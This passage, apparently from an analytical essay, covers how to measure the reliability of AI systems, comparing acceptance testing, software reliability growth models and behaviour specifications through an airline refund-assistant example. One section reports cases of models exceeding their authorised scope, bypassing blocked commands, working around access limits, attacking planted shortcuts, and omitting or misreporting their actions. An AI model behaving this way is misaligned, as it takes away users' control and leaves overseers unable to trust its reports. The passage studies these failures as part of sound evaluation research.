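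A larger fleet would shorten these times. The software engineer Derek Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, took another of their figures, the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate a fatality rate to within 20%. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years, compared with 400 years for the fleet of 100. His arithmetic is right, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads amounts to a commercial launch, so their mileage would come too late for an acceptance test meant to decide whether to launch.

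Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has since covered distances on this scale. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo estimates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, but it still did not have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. This roughly fits Kalra and Paddock's calculations, because reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths in their figures.

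The finding on injuries has some independent support. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. The rate of all crashes that a person would typically report to the police ranged from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

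This mileage covers more than one design, because Waymo combines crash data from successive versions of its software. The company uses the record to check its earlier judgements, and bases each release decision on other evidence, including a safety case with acceptance criteria.

### Forecasting beyond the sample

In a zero-failure test, every safe conversation counts the same. But one question might lead to a wrong promise once in 50 attempts and another once in a billion, and asking each once will probably not reveal the difference. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences to forecast failures in deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test.

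Testers start with a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a model's response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate it by running the query many times. If the unwanted behaviour is producing one exact sentence, they can instead calculate the probability that the model assigns to that sentence. They then rank the queries by this probability. In a sample of 1,000, the highest value marks roughly the top 0.1% of queries. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, testers need the top 0.001%, which their sample is too small to show.

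To estimate it, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Using extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, they assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel tail. On this assumption, the highest score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

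So each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the airline finds that the probability of a wrong promise is 0.1% for a question at the edge of the top 1%, and 1% for one at the edge of the top 0.1%. That tenfold step multiplies −ln p by two-thirds, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more tenfold steps bring it down to about 2.05, so the airline would expect the worst of 100,000 questions to produce a wrong promise about 13% of the time, even though it had seen nothing worse than 1%.

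Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared each forecast with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of that probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

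The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but narrower than what a developer wants to know. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses and looked for a telltale keyword. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

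The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that users do not adapt their queries to the model's responses. Jones and colleagues did not test the method when either assumption fails, and they acknowledge that real adversaries adapt. They also could not check forecasts for billions of queries, because generating that many for comparison would have cost too much. An airline that used the method could learn more about rare failures under its current operational profile, but the forecast could still be wrong if a rail strike changed what customers asked or if they began copying a phrase posted online.

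### Whether a failure rate is a latent quantity

A failure rate is latent in the sense that evaluators have to infer it. The airline observes 299 conversations without a wrong promise and infers something about the underlying rate. Littlewood and Strigini make this inference explicit by treating the failure rate, λ, as an unknown about which an observer has beliefs. An engineer who wanted to avoid latent quantities altogether could report only what happened in the test, which would not help the airline decide about future passengers.

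Measuring a failure rate requires much less theory than measuring an ability, though. The airline could find last year's rate without any inference by reading every conversation and counting the wrong promises. An evaluator who had every answer a model gave last year would still need something like the Rasch model, which assumes a single ability, to turn those answers into a measure of reasoning. The failure rate also does not explain why the assistant fails.

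Counting gives the rate only for past conversations. The airline can estimate next year's rate from a test only by assuming that the assistant, the refund policy and the operational profile will stay much the same. In Butler and Finelli's account, a conventional program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and its failures look random because its inputs vary. A language model can also give different replies to the same question, so its elicitation probability for a question is a tendency it has even if no passenger ever asks that question.

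Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues also need an assumption about how these tendencies vary across questions. If the highest scores do not follow a Gumbel tail, the calculation still produces a forecast, but it will be misleading. An engineer can accept failure rates without accepting that the assistant has a measurable reasoning ability. But the further the forecasts go beyond the sample, the more assumptions the engineer has to defend.

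## Did software testing manage without estimating hidden quantities?

Software engineers have estimated hidden quantities since the early 1970s, and not only failure rates. Before releasing a program, teams wanted to know how many faults remained and how much longer to test. They couldn't count the faults that testing had missed, so they inferred the number from the failures they had already seen.

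Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, distinguishes a failure, when a user sees a program stop delivering the expected service, from a fault, the defect that causes it. Testers observe failures, and programmers then look for the fault behind each one and remove it. If the repairs work, failures become rarer. A software reliability growth model describes this process statistically. Engineers fit it to past failures and use it to forecast how much more testing a program needs, or how reliable it will be when testing ends.

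### Three growth models

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest growth models in 1972. They supposed that a program starts with N faults and that each fault causes failures at the same rate, φ. By the time testers are waiting for failure number i, programmers have removed i − 1 faults, so the program's failure rate is

φ(N − i + 1).

Suppose a program starts with N = 120 faults and φ is 0.02 per hour. Testers see 2.4 failures an hour at first. Once programmers have removed 104 faults, the remaining 16 cause 0.32 failures an hour, and the average wait for the next failure is about three hours. Engineers can't observe N or φ, so they estimate both by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded times between failures most probable.

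The model needs strong assumptions: all faults are equally likely to cause a failure, failures are independent, and programmers remove each fault at once without adding new ones. Testers also have to use the program as its customers will, so the model depends on the operational profile just as an acceptance test does.

Goel and Okumoto replaced the falling steps of this model with a smooth curve in 1979. In their version, the expected number of failures after t hours of testing is

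m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)),

where a is the number of failures that testers would expect to see if they went on for ever, and b is the rate at which each fault shows itself. The actual count varies randomly around the curve. The slope of the curve, abe^(−bt), is the failure intensity, or the expected number of failures per hour at that moment.

With a = 120 and b = 0.02 per hour, testers should have found 120(1 − e^(−2)), or about 104 failures, after 100 hours. About 16 remain, and the intensity has fallen to 0.32 failures an hour. If the team wants to release the program at 0.05 failures an hour, it has to solve 2.4e^(−0.02t) = 0.05. This gives t ≈ 194, so the team needs about 94 more hours of testing and should expect to find about 14 more failures.

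This forecast comes from the times of the failures and an assumption about the shape of the curve. A list of passes and fails does not give it, because after the repairs all 104 cases that once failed would pass, and the list would show a program with no known faults.

In 1984 Musa and Okumoto proposed a logarithmic curve, m(t) = a ln(1 + bt), with different meanings for a and b. The corresponding failure rate is ab/(1 + bt). Each repair lowers that rate by the same percentage, rather than by the same amount as in the Jelinski-Moranda model, so early repairs help more than late ones. That is plausible if testers run into the most troublesome faults first. The curve has no ceiling, so it gives no total number of faults.

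A Musa-Okumoto curve can also match 104 failures after 100 hours and a current intensity of 0.32 failures per hour. On that curve, the program would need about 580 more hours to reach 0.05, six times as long as on the Goel-Okumoto curve. The team could try to use its early records to choose between them, since the Musa-Okumoto curve has about 37 failures in the first ten hours and the Goel-Okumoto curve has about 22.

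### How stable the estimates are

Lyu prints a typical record of 24 failures over 70.7 hours of testing. Fitting the Goel-Okumoto curve to the first 18 failures, then the first 20, and so on, gives very different estimates of the total number of failures.

| Failures recorded | Hours of testing | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37.6 | No finite estimate |
| 20 | 44.1 | 106 |
| 22 | 52.8 | 51 |
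| 24 | 70.7 | 32 |

After 18 failures, the record shows no sign that failures are becoming rarer, so the calculation cannot put an upper limit on how many remain. The last few failures came increasingly far apart, which lowered the estimate. It would have been 86 remaining failures after 44 hours, and eight after another day's testing.

The Jelinski-Moranda model has the same weakness. Abdel-Ghaly (1986) explains in *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models* that it gives a finite number of faults only if the times between failures tend to lengthen. According to Lyu, critics also found the opposite problem. The estimated total was sometimes almost equal to the number of failures already seen, which would encourage a team to release the program too early.

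Even an accurate count of faults would not show how reliable a program is. Sixteen faults that each cause 0.02 failures an hour do as much harm as one fault that causes 0.32, and a hundred faults in code that nobody runs may do none. Abdel-Ghaly therefore treated the fault count as an intermediate figure and judged models by how well they predicted failures. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) also concerns the probability of harm to a user, in this case the chance that the user meets an undiscovered defect.

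### Checking forecasts against later failures

Engineers can check a model's forecast of the next failure against what happens, although they cannot check its estimate of N against the true number. They fit the model to the failures recorded so far, forecast the time to the next one, add that failure to the data when it occurs, and repeat. Each forecast uses only earlier data, so a model cannot do well merely by fitting the past closely.

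A forecast of this kind is a probability distribution. Let F(t) be the model's probability that the next failure comes within t hours. When the failure comes, engineers put the actual time into F and record the result as u. If the estimated failure rate is 0.32 an hour and the next failure comes after one hour, u is 1 − e^(−0.32), or about 0.27. Over many accurate forecasts, the values of u should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The u-plot, which shows the proportion of values at or below each point, should then lie close to a diagonal line. Engineers measure the error by the largest vertical gap between the plot and the diagonal.

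If the true rate is 0.64 an hour, the forecasts are too optimistic. Half the failures then come within 1.08 hours, but the model gave only a 29% probability of a failure that soon. So half the values of u are below 0.29, and the plot bulges above the diagonal.

Because the u-plot shows the direction and size of the error, engineers can also use it to correct later forecasts. Brocklehurst, Chan, Littlewood and Snell called this recalibration in 1990. Engineers replace the original forecast F(t) with G(F(t)), where G(u) is the height of a smoothed u-plot at u. In the example, a stated probability of 29% becomes 50%. The correction works only while the model keeps making the same kind of error, but engineers can check the corrected forecasts in the same way as the originals.

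A u-plot can look good when a model is too optimistic early in a record and too pessimistic later, because the errors cancel out. Engineers therefore also compare models by the prequential likelihood ratio. After each failure, they divide the probability density one model gave to the observed time by the density the other gave it, and multiply the result into a running product. If the product keeps rising, the first model is predicting better.

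### How well the models predicted

Abdel-Ghaly applied these checks to forecasts for 18 records of times between failures, and for others that gave only failure counts per period. Accuracy varied between records, and he concluded that engineers could not trust any model to be useful everywhere. In a related paper that year, he, Chan and Littlewood compared ten models using five evaluation methods. Which model ranked as the best predictor depended on the method, according to Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2013), in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models*.

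Ullah and colleagues ran a larger comparison of eight models on 50 sets of failure data: 22 from system testing, 10 from industrial products in use and 18 from open-source projects. They fitted each model to the first two-thirds of each data set and used it to forecast the rest. The table shows how often four of the models both fitted the early data closely and forecast the final number of failures to within 10%.

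| Model | System testing (22) | Products in use (10) | Open source (18) | All (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection S-shaped | 10 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 12 | 5 | 1 | 18 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 6 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Gompertz | 3 | 2 | 8 | 13 |

The inflection S-shaped model, which allows for a slow start while testers learn how a program works, did best overall but succeeded on fewer than half of the data sets. The Musa-Okumoto model fitted all fifty data sets to some degree and was the best of the eight models on system tests. On open-source projects, however, its forecasts were nearly always wrong and tended to predict too many failures. A manager who chose it because it fitted the early data would often have got inaccurate forecasts.

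Ullah and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds have no basis in earlier research, and a manager who accepted an error of 20% would count more successes. Their open-source records also did not separate testing from ordinary use, which may explain some of the difference between the groups.

### Why no model worked everywhere

Part of the explanation is that the models leave out much of what determines when a program fails. Lyu's examples are the operational environment and a program's own ways of handling faults, which vary from project to project. A failure record also contains little information about the faults themselves. Lyu reports Miller's result that one cannot tell from a single record whether the faults' individual failure rates follow a fixed pattern or are random, because models of either kind can produce the same curve.

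The assumptions can also be wrong. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that defects cluster. In one numerical library, about 80% of the components had no known defects, so finding one defect in a component was a reason to expect more there. They also describe a program that would work 65,535 times and then fail because a counter overflows, with nothing in its past record to warn of the failure.

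The zero-failure rule requires testers to observe no failures and to start again if they see one. Daniels and Tudor go too far when they add that the mathematical models in general require this, because growth models are designed to describe a program that fails and that programmers then repair. Daniels and Tudor's examples of clustering and overflow are stronger objections, because they affect both kinds of calculation.

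Safety standards differ in how they treat statistical claims about software. DO-178C, the main guidance on software for civil aircraft, does not cover the use of reliability models because its drafters thought that the methods then available did not give "results in which confidence can be placed". It also warns that developing software to an assurance level does not assign it a failure rate.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for validating systems at the highest of its four safety levels. An informative annex on existing software sets out how much failure-free use would support a claim at each level. For a system that acts only on demand, a claim at the lowest level requires 300 demands without a failure at 95% confidence, which is the airline's test of 299 conversations, rounded up. A claim at the highest level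 requires 300,000. These figures come from testing a fixed program, so they do not show that the standard endorses growth models, although Daniels and Tudor criticise both methods under the heading of software reliability.

This history weakens the claim that software testing proves evaluators can do without latent quantities. Engineers added them because they had to decide when to stop testing and could not do so from lists of passes and fails alone. But the history doesn't give measurement researchers a model for a general scale of reliability either. Engineers had reason to trust a growth model once its forecasts had come true for the program they were testing, but they had to check it again for the next one. They could do this without establishing that N was the true number of faults.

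### Growth models for AI systems

Programmers usually debug a conventional program one fault at a time, whereas developers often retrain or replace an AI model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes treating retraining, a policy change or a tighter filter as the repair in a reliability growth model. It also says that evidence about a system's reliability expires when its model, documents or tools change.

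The airline's refund assistant shows why the comparison is awkward. Suppose the assistant wrongly promises a refund for a missed flight and the airline rewrites its instructions. After a few months of such repairs, wrong promises might become rarer, roughly following a Goel-Okumoto curve. But the new instructions may change the replies to other questions, which would break the model's assumption that repairs add no faults. The original question may also have led to a wrong promise only 12% of the time, so one safe reply after the rewrite does not show that the fault is gone. If the supplier then replaces the language model, the airline's estimate of the remaining faults describes a system it no longer uses.

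A model that Littlewood and Verrall published in 1973 fits this situation better. In their model, the failure rate after each repair is a random draw from a distribution that can shift as repairs accumulate, so a repair can make the program worse. An airline could treat each new language model as another draw, but it would have few draws to learn from. Lyu's record contains 24 failures from one program, while an airline might change its language model only a few times a year.

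Developers also cannot assume that reliability will improve from one version to the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) examined AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and found that many measures of reliability improved only slightly with newer releases. Reliability rose moderately in a closed simulation with predictable tools and more slowly on open-ended tasks. Most reliability growth models cannot describe a decline, as *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) notes in a study of outages in machine-learning services.

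Researchers have nevertheless fitted growth models to some AI systems. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) fitted them to the failure counts of a system under adversarial attack. It used separate models to describe how the system's accuracy fell during the attack and recovered after retraining.

Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements, in which a self-driving car left autonomous mode, from tests on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They estimated the monthly change in disengagements per mile for four companies. The rate fell at Cruise and Pony AI and stayed flat at Zoox. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its disengagements varied more from month to month than the simplest model allows. After a correction for this, the fall was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers measured trends in an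 observed rate without estimating hidden faults. Each company's trend combines the effects of any software changes it made during the two years.

For language models, the closest parallel to a fault count may be a list of recurring kinds of failure. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) hypothesizes that, within one field of use, the number of kinds discovered grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures observed. This resembles the Musa-Okumoto curve, with failures in place of hours. If it held for refund conversations, the airline would find most of the common kinds early and the rare ones very slowly. The paper acknowledges that it lacks the necessary test, which would take samples of different sizes from one deployment and count the kinds of failure in each.

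*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) reaches the Goel-Okumoto formula by a different route. It treats an agent's run as a series of random moves between states, such as planning or calling a tool, that ends in success or failure. When success is unlikely at any one step and failure is much less likely still, the chance of having succeeded by a given step follows the same curve as the number of faults found over time in debugging. Here the curve describes progress within a single run, during which nobody repairs the agent. In tests on artificial runs modelled on seven agent frameworks, the fitted model's predictions of success were never off by more than about five percentage points. The method still needs testing on runs from real benchmarks.

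Pan and colleagues still list reliability growth across model versions as a direction for research. An airline could try this by forecasting the rate of wrong promises before each change of model, running the same test on the new version and comparing the result with the forecast. With only a few changes a year, the airline would need several years to collect enough comparisons for a useful u-plot.

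## Where would the specification of a general-purpose AI system come from?

The airline's testers can check the refund assistant against the refund policy. The developer of the underlying language model has no comparable document covering everything customers will use the model for, so testers have nothing to compare the model's answers with.

### What to do and how to check it

*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) divides a specification into two parts. A statement specification describes what a task should achieve, and a solution specification describes how to verify the result. For a radio, the statement specification is the circuit diagram, and the solution specification is the set of voltages and currents an engineer should find at different points in the circuit. The paper's examples show that a task can have one without the other.

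| Task | Is it clear what to do? | Is it clear how to check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Solve x³ − x = 0 | Yes | Yes, by substituting the answer into the equation |
| Name the longest river in the world | Yes | No, unless the user already knows |
| Say how long it takes to go from Venice to Paris | No, but the user can add the missing details | No |
| Write a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style | No | No |

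Even the equation takes some care to check, because substitution confirms that 0 and 1 are solutions but does not reveal that −1 is missing unless the checker knows how many solutions to expect. The question about Venice could mean the city in Italy or the place near Los Angeles, and Paris could be in France or Texas, but a user can clarify both in a few words. The user can't clarify the request for a poem this way, because they may not know what a good one looks like before reading it.

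Stoica and colleagues assume an average user for the question about rivers, who might accept "the Mississippi" as an answer when a geographer would not. Whether people can check a task therefore depends partly on who is checking.

Programmers usually work from a specification written before the program, and testers can use the same one. Users of a language model write the specification themselves, in the prompt, when they want an answer. The prompt describes the task and supplies its input, but usually doesn't include a way to check the result.

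Randomness is a smaller obstacle, because engineers can specify a random system exactly. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a queue. If customers arrive at random at an average of 8 an hour, and a clerk can serve an average of 10 an hour, the standard model of such a queue gives an average time from arrival to departure of 1/(10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes. Engineers can time some customers and calculate whether the results fit that average, but they have no such figure for the poem.

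### When nobody knows the right answer

Software testers call it the test oracle problem when nobody can tell, with reasonable effort, whether an output is correct. A lawyer could check a model's summary of a 300-page contract, but checking it might take as long as writing the summary. Another of Stoica and colleagues' examples is the question "Will AGI happen by 2027?", but people do not even agree on what artificial general intelligence is.

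One remedy is to restrict the context of use until someone can supply the answers, as the airline did by limiting its assistant to refunds. EU law relies on a similar restriction when it asks providers to state a system's intended purpose. Stoica and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which Air Canada eventually had to honour its chatbot's wrong answer about whether a customer's ticket qualified for a refund. They suggest specifying the policies that answers should be verified against. For a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a recent model for $1, they suggest rules for a valid offer, such as a minimum price.

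A minimum price is easy to check, but it would not stop a chatbot from promising free repairs for life. Their suggestion for health advice, to write rules for what counts as "safe", leaves the hard part to whoever writes the rules. Restriction would also require the developer of a general-purpose model to give up the generality that customers pay for.

Incomplete specifications are good enough for most conventional software. Engineers can write formal ones and prove that a program meets them, but this is so difficult that they mostly reserve it for products such as computer chips and reactor controls, where a failure is extremely expensive. The makers of a text editor can test the common cases and rely on users to restart it after a crash. Stoica and colleagues think this approach is much less acceptable for a system that makes decisions without human supervision, because no one is there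 to notice the failure.

Testers can also check relations between outputs instead of single answers, a method called metamorphic testing. For example, a program that calculates sines should give the same result for x and π − x, which a tester can check without knowing either sine. The airline could ask its assistant the same question twice, changing only the passenger's name. If the two replies differ on whether a refund is due, at least one must be wrong.

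Matching replies are weaker evidence. If the assistant makes a wrong promise with probability q each time, independently, the two replies differ with probability 2q(1 − q). At the 12% rate for missed flights, they differ about 21% of the time, but they would differ just as often if the assistant were wrong in 88% of cases. An assistant that always promised a refund would pass every such test.

Someone also has to choose the relations. The airline must decide that a passenger's name should make no difference and that the type of fare should. Stoica and colleagues propose a related check, which is to have a model answer the same prompt several times and treat differences between the answers as a possible sign that the prompt is ambiguous. They concede that different answers can all be right, as when two routes take equally long to drive.

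### Published behaviour documents

OpenAI and Anthropic have written documents about how their models should behave in general, which avoids having to list the correct answer to every prompt. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a mixture of explicit limits, such as avoiding extremist content, and more subjective traits, such as expressing empathy. OpenAI updates the Model Spec frequently. Anthropic trains its Claude models against a set of behavioural principles that it calls a constitution.

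These documents work better as statement specifications than as solution specifications. A tester who knows that a model should express empathy still has to decide which replies are empathetic. Developers therefore write narrower rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, describes how the company did this for users under 18. OpenAI turned the Model Spec's principles for teenagers into age-specific policies, trained the model to refuse romantic role play with these users, and tested it on difficult conversations in six categories.

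Ahmed and colleagues used software to turn the published specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts. They collected responses from 16 models made by six developers, and other language models judged how well the responses followed the specifications. Anthropic's models did best, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution.

It is hard to decide from that average whether to accept or reject the model. Like the refund assistant's average error rate, it can hide a serious weakness. A model could score 84% by always following 21 of the 25 principles and never following the other four. The result also depends on the judges. If a language model judge misreads a principle in the same way as the model being tested, it will mark a violation as a success.

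OpenAI teaches its models the Model Spec through many worked examples, so a good result on similar examples may show only that a model has learned those examples. OpenAI built several of its tests for GPT-6 Astra after training, which reduces this problem.

A document can also contain rules that conflict. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to look for contradictions in such documents. It cites OpenAI's own evaluations against the Model Spec, published the same year. The title of *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) indicates that researchers have also found differences in character between models by stress-testing specifications.

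If two rules in a specification contradict each other, a model may be unable to pass the tests for both. Suppose one rule requires an AI agent to finish the user's task and another forbids it to do anything the user has not authorised. If the agent encounters a locked folder, it may have to break one rule to follow the other. Testers can't mark its response until someone decides which rule takes priority.

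### Pass marks and tolerated risk

Even a clear specification does not settle how often a system may fail. The airline can calculate a limit from the losses it is willing to accept. If it handles 100,000 refund conversations a year, loses €200 on each wrong promise and is willing to lose €200,000 a year, it can tolerate 1,000 wrong promises, or 1% of conversations.

Safety engineers start a specification from deaths and injuries. Khlaaf and Myers West trace this approach to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. He recommended that the risk from nuclear power be no higher than the risks people normally accept in daily life, which he put at about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year per million people. He also proposed a design target of 10⁻⁸. Khlaaf and Myers West give this as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 10⁻⁸ works out to 0.01.

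Engineers set the pass mark for a safety device by dividing the tolerated number of accidents per year by the number of times per year the device is needed. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and a worker will die if the relief valve fails. If the tolerated risk is 10⁻⁴ a year, the valve may fail at most 10⁻⁴ / 0.1 = 10⁻³ of the times it is needed, or 0.1%.

Safety integrity levels (SILs), the four levels used in IEC 61508, group such requirements into bands.

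| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Factor by which the device reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The valve falls on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this calculation for the whole model, because it doesn't know how often dangerous situations will arise or how much harm a failure would do. In type certification, aviation regulators avoid this problem by approving a particular design for particular conditions.

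People also disagree about how to add up harms. Starr described a way of valuing risk in which disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. No test can settle whether that is right. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate the risks and let others decide which ones to accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both. They criticise Google DeepMind for proposing to set a robustness target on the basis of a safety case, since a safety case should show that a system meets a target already derived from society's tolerance for risk. They also object when developers claim that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining or quantifying the term. For military systems, they reject average human performance as a pass mark because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Waymo's comparisons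 with human drivers would face a similar objection if the company used them as its only criterion.

Khlaaf and Myers West themselves say that governments have not agreed on tolerable risks for AI, so a developer ready to release a model has to use its own standard. This gives companies a practical reason to set pass marks for now, but no special authority to decide what risks other people should bear. The objection is weaker for the airline, which would itself pay for most of its assistant's mistakes.

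### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped plans for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model intended for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain said it also fell short in how it reported its work to users. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and misreported its actions.

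Jain's comments amount to a statement specification that the system should stay within the authorised scope and report the work accurately. The press accounts include no failure rates, number of test tasks or pass mark. OpenAI had published more detail about its tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Those tests give some idea of what a solution specification for "staying within scope" might look like.

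| Test situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has blocked a command as unsafe | Retrying a similar command or bypassing the block | 5% | 0% |
| The model meets an access error or other warning at work | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| A hacking exercise contains a planted shortcut outside the assigned target | Attacking the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
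| Simulated office work, without a policy on when to ask the user | Unauthorised payments, leaked data and other unintended outcomes | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Replays of 54,218 internal coding tasks | Behaviour a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate ranges from about 0.1% to 64%, depending on what testers ask it to do and what they count as a failure. Most of the tests put a model in situations designed to tempt it, so their results do not show how often it fails in ordinary use. OpenAI also warns that a zero failure rate in the hacking exercise does not establish that GPT-6 Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. OpenAI released the model despite a 19% failure rate on warnings, in mostly low-stakes situations, so it evidently did not require a perfect result on that test.

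OpenAI supplied part of the missing specification by giving its models a policy on when to stop and ask the user. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate in simulated office work fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

But a system may still violate an explicit limit. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyber operations before its release. The model completed an unauthorised software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, it continued after the testers told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests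 without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stayed within scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests but worse in the institute's, so a pass mark for "staying within scope" means little unless the test is also specified.

GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it was hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. An agent that gave up at every obstacle would rarely exceed its authority, but it would be as useless as a refund assistant that sends every passenger to the call centre.

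OpenAI kept its tests of whether a model stays within limits. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on blocked commands, warnings and planted shortcuts. The company had paused training of its most capable models after a separate incident in which an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It later resumed training with internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Cutting off access protects outsiders during training even if a model still ignores its limits.

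On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI reported that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

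OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model reported its work poorly. GPT-6.2 Astra may have reported its work better, or OpenAI may have considered its omissions less serious than the earlier model's failures. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's results and a stated pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standard.

OpenAI also leaves part of the specification to the developers who build products with its models. Its guide to GPT-6.2 recommends that they spell out the outcome they want and which decisions need the user's input, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports. The suggested prompts let the model make reasonable, reversible assumptions but require it to check before doing anything irreversible or destructive. An airline using these prompts would have to decide whether promising a refund is reversible.

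## How do developers of language-model applications test against their own criteria?

Companies that build products on a language model often work out their specification while they test. They look at what the product does, decide which replies are failures, and turn those decisions into tests for every later version. Engineers call this evaluation-driven development.

It resembles an older practice in ordinary software, acceptance test-driven development, in which customers, developers and testers agree on the acceptance tests before anyone writes the program. For a library's lending system, they might agree that when a registered user borrows a book, the catalogue lists it as on loan. Working through the example raises questions about the requirement, such as what should happen if the book is already out. The developers then write code until the tests pass.

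An airline could start building its refund assistant in the same way, with tests taken from its refund policy. A conventional program does little that its programmers didn't write, but a language model can talk about refunds before the airline has written anything, and can go wrong in ways nobody thought to forbid. The airline therefore has to get many of its tests from conversations.

### From conversations to a release decision

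The airline's team starts by reading conversations from a trial with passengers or with staff playing passengers. They note what went wrong in each one and sort the notes into kinds of failure. Suppose they read 200 conversations and find faults in 30. In 14 of these the assistant asks for the booking reference twice, in seven it quotes an old policy, in five it refuses a refund that is due, and in four it promises a refund that isn't due. The team might work on the mistaken refund promises first because they cost the most, although they are the rarest.

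Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early changes to a product tend to have large effects, which a small set can reveal. But showing that the assistant meets its 1% limit takes at least 299 conversations, so a set this small can't do it. The pass rate on these tasks also doesn't indicate the failure rate in ordinary use, because they are all questions that an earlier version got wrong.

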